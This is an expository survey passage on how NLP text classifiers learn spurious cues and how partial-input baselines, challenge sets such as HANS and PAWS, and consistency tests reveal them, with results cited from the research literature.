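# Spurious cues in text classifiers, and how adversarial and consistency tests expose them

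## What text classifiers learn and how they are tested

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts email into spam and not-spam, and a sentiment classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled, and many score well on test data while relying on features that have little to do with the question. For example, a classifier may treat the word "not" as a sign of contradiction, or a film director's name as a sign of praise. Such a feature, called a spurious cue, "shortcut" or "spurious pattern", predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. Adversarial and consistency tests can reveal reliance on these cues that an ordinary test score does not show.

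### Training by lowering the average error

A programmer can write a classifier's rules by hand, for instance "if the review contains 'love', and 'don't' does not come before it, answer positive". Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that such rules break easily. The usual method is to fit a program to a training set of texts with their correct labels. The book's example is logistic regression, one of the simplest methods. The classifier describes a film review by six numbers, such as how many positive words it contains and whether "no" occurs. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and turns z into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). For a short review that calls a film hokey and second-rate but enjoyable, z is 0.833 and the probability of "positive" is 0.70.

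During training, the program compares the classifier's probabilities with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows with the error. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36 and a probability of 0.30 gives a loss of 1.20. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

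In logistic regression, each training example pushes a feature's weight in proportion to (y − p) · x, where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, p is the classifier's current probability of "positive", and x is the value of the feature. In an invented set of 1,000 training reviews, 40 mention a certain director, 36 of them positive and 4 negative. If all weights start at zero, p is 0.5 everywhere, and the 40 reviews push the weight of the director's name by 36 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 16 units in the positive direction. The push falls to zero only when the classifier's probabilities for those 40 reviews add up to 36. If other words in the reviews help raise the total to 36, the name ends up with a smaller weight. The update does not depend on why the name goes with praise, so any feature that reduces the error left over by the other features gets a weight.

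Neural networks build their own features instead of taking a list from the programmer, but they train on the same kind of objective. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this makes things worse, if anything. In their account, training picks up whatever separates the classes in the given dataset, and the standard loss gives little pressure to learn more once a simple predictor works.

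### The tasks, and two ways to build a classifier

Most of the research on spurious cues concerns five tasks.

- Sentiment classification sorts opinions by whether they are favourable. "The cast is superb" is positive.
- Natural language inference (NLI) takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the label says whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. "A man is playing a guitar on stage" entails "A man is making music", contradicts "The man is asleep" and leaves "The man is famous" open.
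- Paraphrase detection also takes two sentences, and the label says whether they mean the same. "Flights from Boston to Denver" and "flights from Denver to Boston" do not, although they share every word.
- Reading comprehension takes a passage and a question. In an example that Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, reprint, the passage mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game, and the answer is "John Elway". Strictly this is classification only when the system chooses from a list of answers, but systems that mark a stretch of the passage train in much the same way.
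- Toxicity detection flags abusive comments. "You are an idiot, like everyone who voted for you" is toxic, and "I think the mayor's plan is a mistake" is not.

Classifiers for these tasks now usually start from a language model, a neural network already trained on a lot of text to predict words. Developers can fine-tune the model by adding an output layer for the labels and continuing training on labelled examples. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its relatives are the standard base for fine-tuning. Alternatively, users can prompt a large language model by describing the task in words and reading the label off its reply. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) calls a prompt without worked examples zero-shot and one with a few examples few-shot.

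Prompting has not displaced fine-tuning. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned models of the BERT family matched and often beat prompted ones, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and latency. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), prompted models equalled or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but most of them trailed it on genre and topic. The choice of method matters for spurious cues because fine-tuning fits a classifier's weights to one labelled dataset, including its accidental patterns. A zero-shot model avoids this fitting but brings associations from its earlier training, and the examples in a few-shot prompt can be unbalanced.

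### A director's name as a sign of praise

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, give the example of a sentiment classifier that labelled a negative film review positive. The reviewer writes that Spielberg "is a great spinner of a yarn" but that this time he "just didn't do it for me". Wang and colleagues trace the mistake to the training data, where "Spielberg" occurred mostly in positive reviews. In their second example, the classifier labelled a favourable remark about the subway negative because it contained "New York Subway", a phrase associated with negative labels.

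This is an excellent illustration but weak evidence. They report no counts for the name "Spielberg", and the sentence also contains "great", which could have misled the classifier on its own. To test whether the name mattered, one would have to change it, leave "great" in place and see whether the classifier's answer changed.

Wang and colleagues first ranked words by attention, the internal weight a BERT classifier gives each input word. They then compared rankings across kinds of review, because "good" should matter everywhere and "Spielberg" only for films. Finally, they replaced each suspect word with near-synonyms and kept the words for which accuracy changed most. Human annotators judged whether the remaining words really determined the sentiment. By that standard, all of the top 50 words for kitchen goods were spurious, including brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart, as were 32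 percent of those for film reviews. However, when Wang and colleagues masked the spurious words during training, a classifier trained on kitchen reviews improved only from 71.5 to 72.8 percent on film reviews.

A cue can also be present in the data without the classifier using it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) note in *UNMASK* that in MNLI, a large NLI dataset, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" occurs, but that this alone doesn't show whether a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. Their method therefore removes a suspected cue from the text and measures how much the prediction changes. It confirmed reliance on several cues in NLI but none in sentiment classification. The sentiment result is a reason not to generalise too readily from the Spielberg example, but a limited one, because they searched for candidate cues in samples of 5,000 texts and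 could easily have missed a name that appears in only a handful of reviews.

### Why an in-distribution test misses the cue

The usual way to test a classifier is to measure its accuracy on part of the labelled data that was set aside before training. This is called an in-distribution test because the test examples come from the same source as the training data and were collected in the same way. It is good at detecting a classifier that has only memorised its training examples, because memorised answers do not help with new ones.

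A spurious cue passes the same check, because it predicts the label as well in the held-out part as it did in training. Suppose the invented reviews above come with a test set of another 1,000, in which 40 again mention the director and 36 of those are positive. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever the name occurs is right on 36 of the 40, or 90 percent. If it is right on 85 percent of all other reviews, relying on the name raises its overall score. If 36 of the 40 reviews were negative instead, its accuracy on them would drop to 10 percent, but its overall score would still be 82 percent. So even when the cue misleads on the test set, the problem can go unnoticed unless someone looks at those 40 reviews separately.

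In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, so it had been relying on position. No number of test pictures with the original arrangement could have revealed this, because all three rules give the same answers on them.

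In a text dataset, the "arrangement" is whatever the collection procedure produced. Schlegel and colleagues observe that in most language datasets it reflects the habits of crowd workers who follow instructions to write or label examples. If the people who write contradictions tend to use "never", the pattern will appear in both the training and test data, and collecting more examples in the same way would not remove it.

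Classifiers can score much lower on tests that reverse a spurious cue than on in-distribution tests, so a high in-distribution score does not rule out reliance on the cue. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted marker words into Amazon book reviews that a classifier had to sort into helpful and unhelpful. The marker agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in one half of the training data and 90 percent in the other. The classifier, a linear layer on top of a small, frozen BERT-type model, reached 81.4 percent accuracy on an in-distribution test but only 11.7 percent on reviews where the marker always pointed to the wrong label. A rule that used only the marker would have got 80 percent of the training reviews right and none of the reversed ones, so the classifier behaved much like that rule. The case was deliberately hard, because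 the researchers had also corrupted a fifth of the labels, which made the real evidence in the reviews less reliable.

### From artifacts to "shortcut learning"

The standard early example of reliance on spurious cues is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language, as Oskar Pfungst's 1911 book recounts. In language processing, reports of such cues began to accumulate in 2017 and 2018. Schwartz and colleagues found that the candidate endings in a story-completion dataset contained cues to the right choice. Gururangan and colleagues, and separately Poliak and colleagues, showed that the wording of the hypothesis is a good predictor of the label in several NLI datasets. Gururangan and colleagues called such cues annotation artifacts, because they enter a dataset through the way people write or label its examples. In 2020 Schlegel and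 colleagues surveyed 69 papers on such weaknesses, six from 2014 to 2017 and 38 from 2019 alone. In the same year Geirhos and colleagues grouped these findings with similar ones from computer vision and animal psychology under the name "shortcut learning", meaning that a system learns rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of their examples was BERT on a dataset of arguments, where the presence of "not" was enough to predict the answer better than chance.

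### Adversarial tests and consistency tests

Suppose a classifier labels the review "Nolan's new film drags, and I left before the end" as negative, but labels it as positive when "Nolan's" is changed to "Spielberg's".

In an adversarial test, people or an algorithm search for inputs that a given model gets wrong. Here they would start from the Nolan review, which the classifier gets right, and try edits that don't affect the correct label until one of them, the change to "Spielberg", produced a wrong answer.

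A consistency test checks whether a model's answers to related inputs are related in the way the correct answers must be. For example, if two copies of a film review differ only in the director's name, a classifier that judges whether the reviewer liked the film should give the same answer for both. A classifier that gives different answers fails the test.

A perturbation is an edit to an input, and it is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. A consistent classifier should keep its answer after a label-preserving perturbation but change it when the correct answer changes, as it would if "drags" became "is a joy from start to finish" and the early exit were removed. Consistency does not guarantee correctness, since a classifier that called both of the original reviews positive would pass the check but misclassify both.

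It can be hard to tell whether an edit preserves the correct label. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) report in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* that a significant share of the examples from several automatic methods have a different correct label, or one that human raters cannot agree on. The synonym swaps of Wang, Yang and colleagues, which amount to a consistency test though they do not use the term, show a milder version of this problem. In one complaint about a storage product, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive. But the edited sentence refers to keeping "loaf I made fresh", and this unnatural wording may have contributed to the flip.

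The literature uses "adversarial" and "consistency" loosely. Schlegel and colleagues call data "adversarial" if its purpose is to make a class of models do badly while people do as well as before, which covers fixed test sets as well as searches. Wang, Wang and Yang cite HANS, a fixed collection of NLI pairs, as an example of adversarial attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, classify HANS under dataset biases and reserve "adversarial" for text that someone has modified to make a trained model fail. But they describe a robust model as one whose output stays the same when an edit preserves the meaning, which is a consistency requirement. "Consistency" can also mean that a summary agrees with its source, or that a model repeats its answer when someone asks the same question again.

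From here on, an adversarial test is one that involves searching for inputs that make a particular model fail. A challenge set is a fixed test set, such as HANS, built so that relying on a suspected cue gives the wrong answer. A consistency test compares a model's answers to different inputs, whether or not a search produced those inputs.

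## Tests that withhold part of the input

Nobody can tell from the hypothesis "The man is asleep" whether it contradicts a premise they have not read. A classifier that receives only hypotheses should therefore do no better than guessing. If it does much better, something in the wording of the hypotheses must go with the labels. A classifier trained and tested on only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

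1. Decide which part of each example to keep, for instance the hypothesis.
2. Delete the rest from every training and test example, but keep the labels.
3. Train a new classifier on the shortened training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the shortened test examples.

The usual comparison is with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. With three equally common labels, this is about 33 percent. The new classifier in step 3 is necessary because one trained on complete pairs would not have been trained on inputs without a premise, so its errors would be weak evidence about the data.

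### Hypotheses without premises

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains more than half a million sentence pairs. Crowd workers read a photograph's caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one the caption entails, one it contradicts and one it leaves open. Workers wrote the hypotheses for MNLI in much the same way, but with premises from more kinds of text, including fiction and telephone conversations.

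In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67.0 percent accuracy on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3 percent. On MNLI it reached 53.9 percent, against a baseline of 35.4, for test pairs from the same genres as the training data, and 52.3 against 35.2 for other genres. More powerful classifiers did little better. Feng and colleagues got 70.1 percent on SNLI hypotheses with BERT, so most of the usable signal seems to lie in individual words and short phrases.

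Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a recurrent neural network, which beat the majority baseline on six.

| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | Crowd workers wrote them | 69.0 | 34.3 |
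| MNLI (development data) | 425,000 | Crowd workers wrote them | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | 150,000 | Conversion from another task | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | 150,000 | Conversion from another task | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| JOCI | 30,000 | Automatic, with human labels | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SciTail | 25,000 | Automatic, with human labels | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| SICK | 10,000 | Automatic, with human labels | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | 10,000 | Automatic, with human labels | 42.4 | 42.4 |
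| ADD-1 | 5,000 | Automatic, with human labels | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| DPR | 3,400 | Conversion from another task | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Relative to the majority baseline, the gains are largest where crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, but Poliak and colleagues found no clear overall relation between the gain and how a dataset was made. Dataset size confounds the comparison, because all four datasets without a gain have 10,000 pairs or fewer and all six with a gain have at least 25,000. The network may have had too few examples to learn the cues in the smaller datasets.

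Poliak and colleagues looked for words that gave the label away by computing the share of each word's occurrences that fell under each label. In SNLI, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" that they counted were in contradictions, as were 88 percent of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" and 84 percent of the 49 occurrences of "cat". For "tall", 93 percent of occurrences were in neutral hypotheses, and for "instrument", 90 percent were in entailed ones. In MPE, where the network did no better than the majority baseline, most of the highest shares were between 50 and 67 percent. Rare words can have a skewed share by chance, so identifying the real cues among them requires a statistical test.

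Gururangan and colleagues used a different measure of association and found similar cue words. They also found that sentence length was a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, counting punctuation marks, while 60 percent of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

### How crowd workers' habits produce cues

Gururangan and colleagues attribute these patterns to the shortcuts workers use to write many hypotheses quickly. Replacing "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument" gives a safe entailment. Adding a purpose or a cause gives a sentence that may or may not be true, and saying that someone is sleeping contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" probably became a sign of contradiction because so many of the photographs show dogs.

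The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as a neutral example. In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody compared workers who had read different guidelines.

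The story cloze task provides better evidence that the writing task itself changes the wording. In this task, a system reads four sentences of a story and chooses between a coherent and an incoherent ending. The same worker wrote both endings, so differences between writers cannot reveal which one is coherent. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a logistic regression classifier that picked the coherent ending 72.4 percent of the time without the story, where guessing would give 50 percent. The best system at the time was 2.3 points better. The classifier used the length of the ending, short sequences of words or parts of speech, and sequences of four characters. Incoherent endings more often began with a name, and coherent ones more often contained "and".

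Schwartz and colleagues also tried their classifier on COPA, another test of common sense, whose makers had told the writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. The classifier scored 53.2 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Simple instructions may therefore help reduce spurious cues, although COPA's small size (1,000 examples) could also account for some of the difference.

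A hypothesis-only classifier can also learn cues that are not annotation artifacts in this sense. In FN+, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produced ungrammatical sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, against 20 percent of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed. In SPR, many hypotheses are true or false whatever the premise, since experts, for example, are sentient and a campaign is not. A classifier can learn such facts about the world, but its score still shows that the dataset does not require it to use the premise.

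### Missing passages and missing evidence

Reading comprehension tests can withhold either the question or the passage. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) did both on five datasets. They kept each classifier's design and scrambled the input, assigning questions at random or filling the passage with random words around the candidate answers. The results varied a lot.

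- bAbI consists of 20 sets of computer-generated questions. Classifiers without the right question got more than 50 percent on 14 of them. On one set, a classifier without the passage got 91 percent, against 93 percent with the full input.
- The Children's Book Test asks for a word missing from a sentence, given the 20 sentences before it. For missing verbs, a classifier that had only the incomplete sentence got 55.7 percent and one with the full input got 52.5.
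- Who-did-What asks for a person's name missing from a news article, with a second article as the passage. In its stricter version, a classifier with only the passage got 52.2 percent, against 67.0 with the full input.
- In the CNN dataset, anonymous markers stand in for the names in news articles. The passage alone gave 38.3 percent and the full input 77.8.
- In SQuAD, the system marks the answer in the passage. On a score for word overlap with the correct answer, the passage alone gave 14.8 percent and the full input 79.1.

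When a classifier given partial input beats one given the full input, the full-input classifier is flawed too. On one bAbI set, the score was 60 percent without the right question and only 39 percent with it, even though the second classifier had more information. The Children's Book result need not reflect a spurious cue, since the rest of a sentence is real evidence about its missing verb. But it does show that the test hardly measures whether a system has used the earlier sentences.

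Fact checking resembles NLI, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and evidence in place of the premise. In FEVER, a dataset based on Wikipedia, the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT trained on the claims alone reached 61.7 percent accuracy, against a majority baseline of 33.3 percent. Annotators had made false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83 percent of the occurrences of "did not" and 87 percent of those of "refused to" were in refuted claims.

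Some claims can be recognized as false from general knowledge, so Schuster and colleagues checked how much such knowledge contributed to claim-only results. A simpler claim-only network scored 57.3 percent when it started from word representations learned from a large body of other text, and 54.1 percent when it started from random ones. Most of its success therefore came from patterns in FEVER itself.

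They then built a test set in which the claim alone gives no clue to the label. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that supports it. The researchers wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American. Combining each claim with the other pair's evidence gives two more pairs, both labelled "refutes". Every claim occurs once with each label, so a classifier that ignores the evidence is right exactly half the time. This symmetric test set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original ones. Two people who labelled a sample of 285 agreed with the intended labels in 94 percent of cases.

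Three classifiers trained on claims and evidence scored 80.8 to 86.2 percent on the ordinary supported and refuted claims, but 55.9 to 58.7 percent on the newly written pairs. This suggests that they relied on the claims even though they had the evidence. However, many of the new pairs contradict real facts, which could mislead a classifier that has learned those facts elsewhere. Schuster and colleagues then gave more weight to training examples in which a give-away phrase appeared with a label other than its usual one. This raised two classifiers' accuracy on the new pairs by 3.4 and 3.3 points. The phrases were therefore part of the problem, but most of the drop remained. Later methods did somewhat better. The highest score listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) is 66.3 percent, compared with 55.1 for ordinary BERT.

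A claim-only baseline makes sense only if the withheld text is evidence for or against the claim. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, got 61.5 percent on FEVER with claims alone and 88.9 percent when the evidence was added. RoBERTa did better with the claim alone on two other datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, but the second sentence in those datasets is not such evidence.

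### Answer options without the question

Researchers can run the same test on a large language model without training it. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the four options of multiple-choice questions but not the questions, along with 5 to 25 worked examples in the same format. Accuracy was significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The highest accuracy was 58.5 percent, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a dataset about how everyday situations continue. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model generated the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped.

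They tested three explanations:

- **Memorisation.** They gave the models the question with blank options, with no options, or with the correct option repeated four times, so that only a model that remembered the answer's letter could do well. Accuracy was slightly above the baseline in one case and no higher than the baseline in the others.
- **Cues in single options.** They asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. In most cases this gave lower accuracy than showing all four together, so the models were probably comparing options.
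- **Guessing the question.** They asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On a set of science questions, they examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and picked the correct option. In 42 percent of these, its question had the same meaning as the original.

The last result makes choices-only scores harder to interpret than hypothesis-only scores. A model can do well without seeing the question by inferring it from the choices, which is quite different from treating "not" as a sign of a wrong answer.

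Newer benchmarks have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer from the options alone. It got 34 percent on SuperGPQA, where guessing gives 10 percent, and 51 percent on MMMU-Pro, whose questions are about images and have ten options. The study attributes the problem partly to wrong options written by language models. MMLU-Pro's developers, for example, used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten.

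Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not seem to be much better than other models at answering multiple-choice questions from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared answers with and without these steps in 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 combinations when the models had the full input, but in only 15 when they had just the options. The written steps showed some simple shortcuts and some less objectionable strategies.

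*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed questions, has three language models answer each item without seeing the question, and considers how they reached the answer before counting the item as having a shortcut. In ordinary tests, models did much better on items that they could answer from the options alone. On items that met the toolkit's stricter standard for a shortcut, they did slightly worse than on the rest. Some items that models can answer without the question may therefore simply be easy.

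### Whether a classifier with the full input uses the cue

Gururangan and colleagues split the NLI test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three leading classifiers, all trained on complete pairs, scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such classifiers rely heavily on annotation artifacts. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on the hard part by construction, so a classifier that scores 72.7 percent there must also be using something else, most likely the premise.

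Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models ignore the premise. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise to change the label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. This contradicts the original premise, in which she is walking the ox in a green field. In the rewritten premise she is on its back in the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A classifier that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer.

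Srikanth and Rudinger made 50 edits for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary complete pairs, gave the new correct label in 76 to 90 percent of cases for five of the changes, but in only 42 percent for changes from neutral to entailment. The average was about 73 percent, compared with 91 percent on the ordinary SNLI test. On another 300 edits, in a related task about evidence that strengthens or weakens a conclusion, its accuracy was about 75 percent. The "they don't" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, and Srikanth and Rudinger themselves conclude that the classifier overcomes the artifacts in many cases but not all. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and found that classifiers trained on full inputs may still rely on one part, depending on the task and the data.

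The benefit of the premise can vary between test sets, even for a single classifier. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) compared RoBERTa trained on its complete premise-hypothesis pairs with RoBERTa trained on only the hypotheses. On MNLI, the model trained on pairs scored about 86 percent and the hypothesis-only model scored between 52 and 55. The premise hardly helped on the second and third rounds of ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool existing classifiers. The model trained on pairs scored 43.3 and 43.0 percent on those rounds, and the hypothesis-only model scored 42.6 and 41.5.

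*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested multiple-choice question answering in 27 models, including OpenAI's o3, on 15 benchmarks. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did significantly better than when they had to answer the same questions without options. They evidently use information in the options as well as the question, but some of this use is legitimate, such as checking each option against the question. Proving that a classifier depends on a particular cue requires an experiment that adds or removes that cue.

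### Cues that a partial-input baseline misses

Feng and colleagues showed with an artificial dataset that a low partial-input score does not prove the data clean. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
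| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A classifier given both sentences can score 100 percent by learning these nine combinations, without understanding any of the other words.

Feng and colleagues then looked for cues of this kind in SNLI itself by giving BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone to 74.6 percent, which amounts to solving 15 percent of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. Adding the word "camera" led BERT to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children in the training captions smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues regard such patterns as artifacts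 because the extra noun looks useless to a human reader. Some of the 15 percent may not be artifacts, though, since a last noun such as "guitar" would be good evidence for a hypothesis that mentions an instrument.

A low score can also mean that the baseline was too weak. The paper that introduced the story cloze task reported nine simple methods that all performed at about chance, but Schwartz and colleagues later reached 72.4 percent from the endings alone. SWAG, another multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers selected because they fooled a group of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones. BERT then solved the dataset easily when given the full input. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that cues may have survived the selection, though BERT may also just have been better at the task than the earlier classifiers.

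## Test sets on which the cue gives the wrong answer

A partial-input baseline cannot detect a cue that depends on both sentences together, such as how many words they share. To test for one, researchers can guess the rule a model may be using and write examples on which that rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose they suspect that an NLI model answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. "The dog chased the cat" does not entail "The cat chased the dog", although both contain the same words. On a hundred such pairs, a model that follows the rule gets them all wrong, a model that uses word order gets nearly all of them right, and a coin toss gets about half right.

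The set also needs pairs on which the rule is right, because otherwise a model that always answered "not entailment" would get a perfect score. A model that always answered "entailment" would give the same answers on the set as one that follows the rule, and only their scores on ordinary examples would distinguish them. A challenge set doesn't require a search, as an adversarial test does, or a comparison of answers, as a consistency test does.

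### HANS and the overlap rules

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built around three rules that a model might learn from NLI data:

- **Lexical overlap.** A premise entails every hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence.** A premise entails every unbroken stretch of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
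- **Constituent.** A premise entails every complete grammatical unit within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule. All three work well on MNLI. Its training data contain 2,158 entailed pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 pairs that break it. Even those 261 may not keep a model from learning the rule. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle these with a separate rule about negation.

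For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that produce entailed pairs and five that produce non-entailed ones. One non-entailed template produces the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran". A program filled each template 1,000 times, for a total of 30,000 pairs. They chose the vocabulary so that every hypothesis would be plausible, since a model could reject "The book read the student" without looking at the premise. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each construction the templates required. HANS has only two labels, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

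BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 84 percent on the MNLI test set. Its results on HANS depended almost entirely on the correct label.

| Rule | MNLI pairs that fit it | MNLI pairs that break it | BERT on entailed HANS pairs (%) | BERT on non-entailed HANS pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 98 | 16 |

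BERT's accuracy over all of HANS was about 55 percent, close to what guessing would give, but the split by label shows that it nearly always answered "entailment". Three older networks trained on MNLI did the same, and none got more than 11 percent on any group of non-entailed pairs. BERT did not follow the rules in every case. It got 0 percent when subject and object were swapped, but 50 percent on clauses that begin with words like "if" or "unless".

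The result has been replicated, though the scores vary between training runs. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT on MNLI again in 2026, it scored 84.6 percent on MNLI and 9.5 ± 9.8 percent on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs.

HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76 percent, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded everyone who failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97 percent. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75 and 77 percent), so they were probably not using the overlap rules.

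### Paraphrases and scrambled words

Classifiers can learn a similar rule from paraphrase data. The Quora Question Pairs dataset (QQP) has about 400,000 pairs of questions, but only about 1,000 pairs use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80 percent of those are paraphrases. Training on QQP therefore does little to make a classifier use word order.

To test this, *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) used a program to swap words or names of the same kind within a sentence, and kept the results that a language model scored as natural enough. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Human annotators corrected or rejected clumsy sentences. Five raters then judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and the dataset includes only pairs on which at least four agreed. Although PAWS stands for "Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling", it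 is a challenge set in the sense used here, because the program did not search for pairs that a particular classifier got wrong.

BERT trained on QQP scored 90.5 percent on QQP and 33.5 percent on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31 percent of those pairs are paraphrases, so a classifier that labeled every pair a paraphrase would have scored about the same on them.

Zhang and colleagues then added roughly 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data. BERT's score on PAWS rose to 85.0 percent, and its score on QQP did not change. The PAWS score of a much simpler classifier, which represents a sentence by its words and pairs of adjacent words, rose only from 29.0 to 30.0 percent. BERT could evidently learn the distinction, but it had not learned it from QQP alone.

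Swapping words can introduce a cue of its own. In sentences from Wikipedia, 88 percent of the swaps changed the meaning, so a classifier trained on them could have learned to treat a change in word order as a sign that two sentences are not paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues therefore added sentences that a program had translated into German and back. The translation usually kept the meaning but often changed the word order.

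### Arguments with the claim reversed

Some challenge sets neutralise a cue instead of reversing it. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, the model has to choose which of two warrants, or assumptions, links a given reason to a given claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

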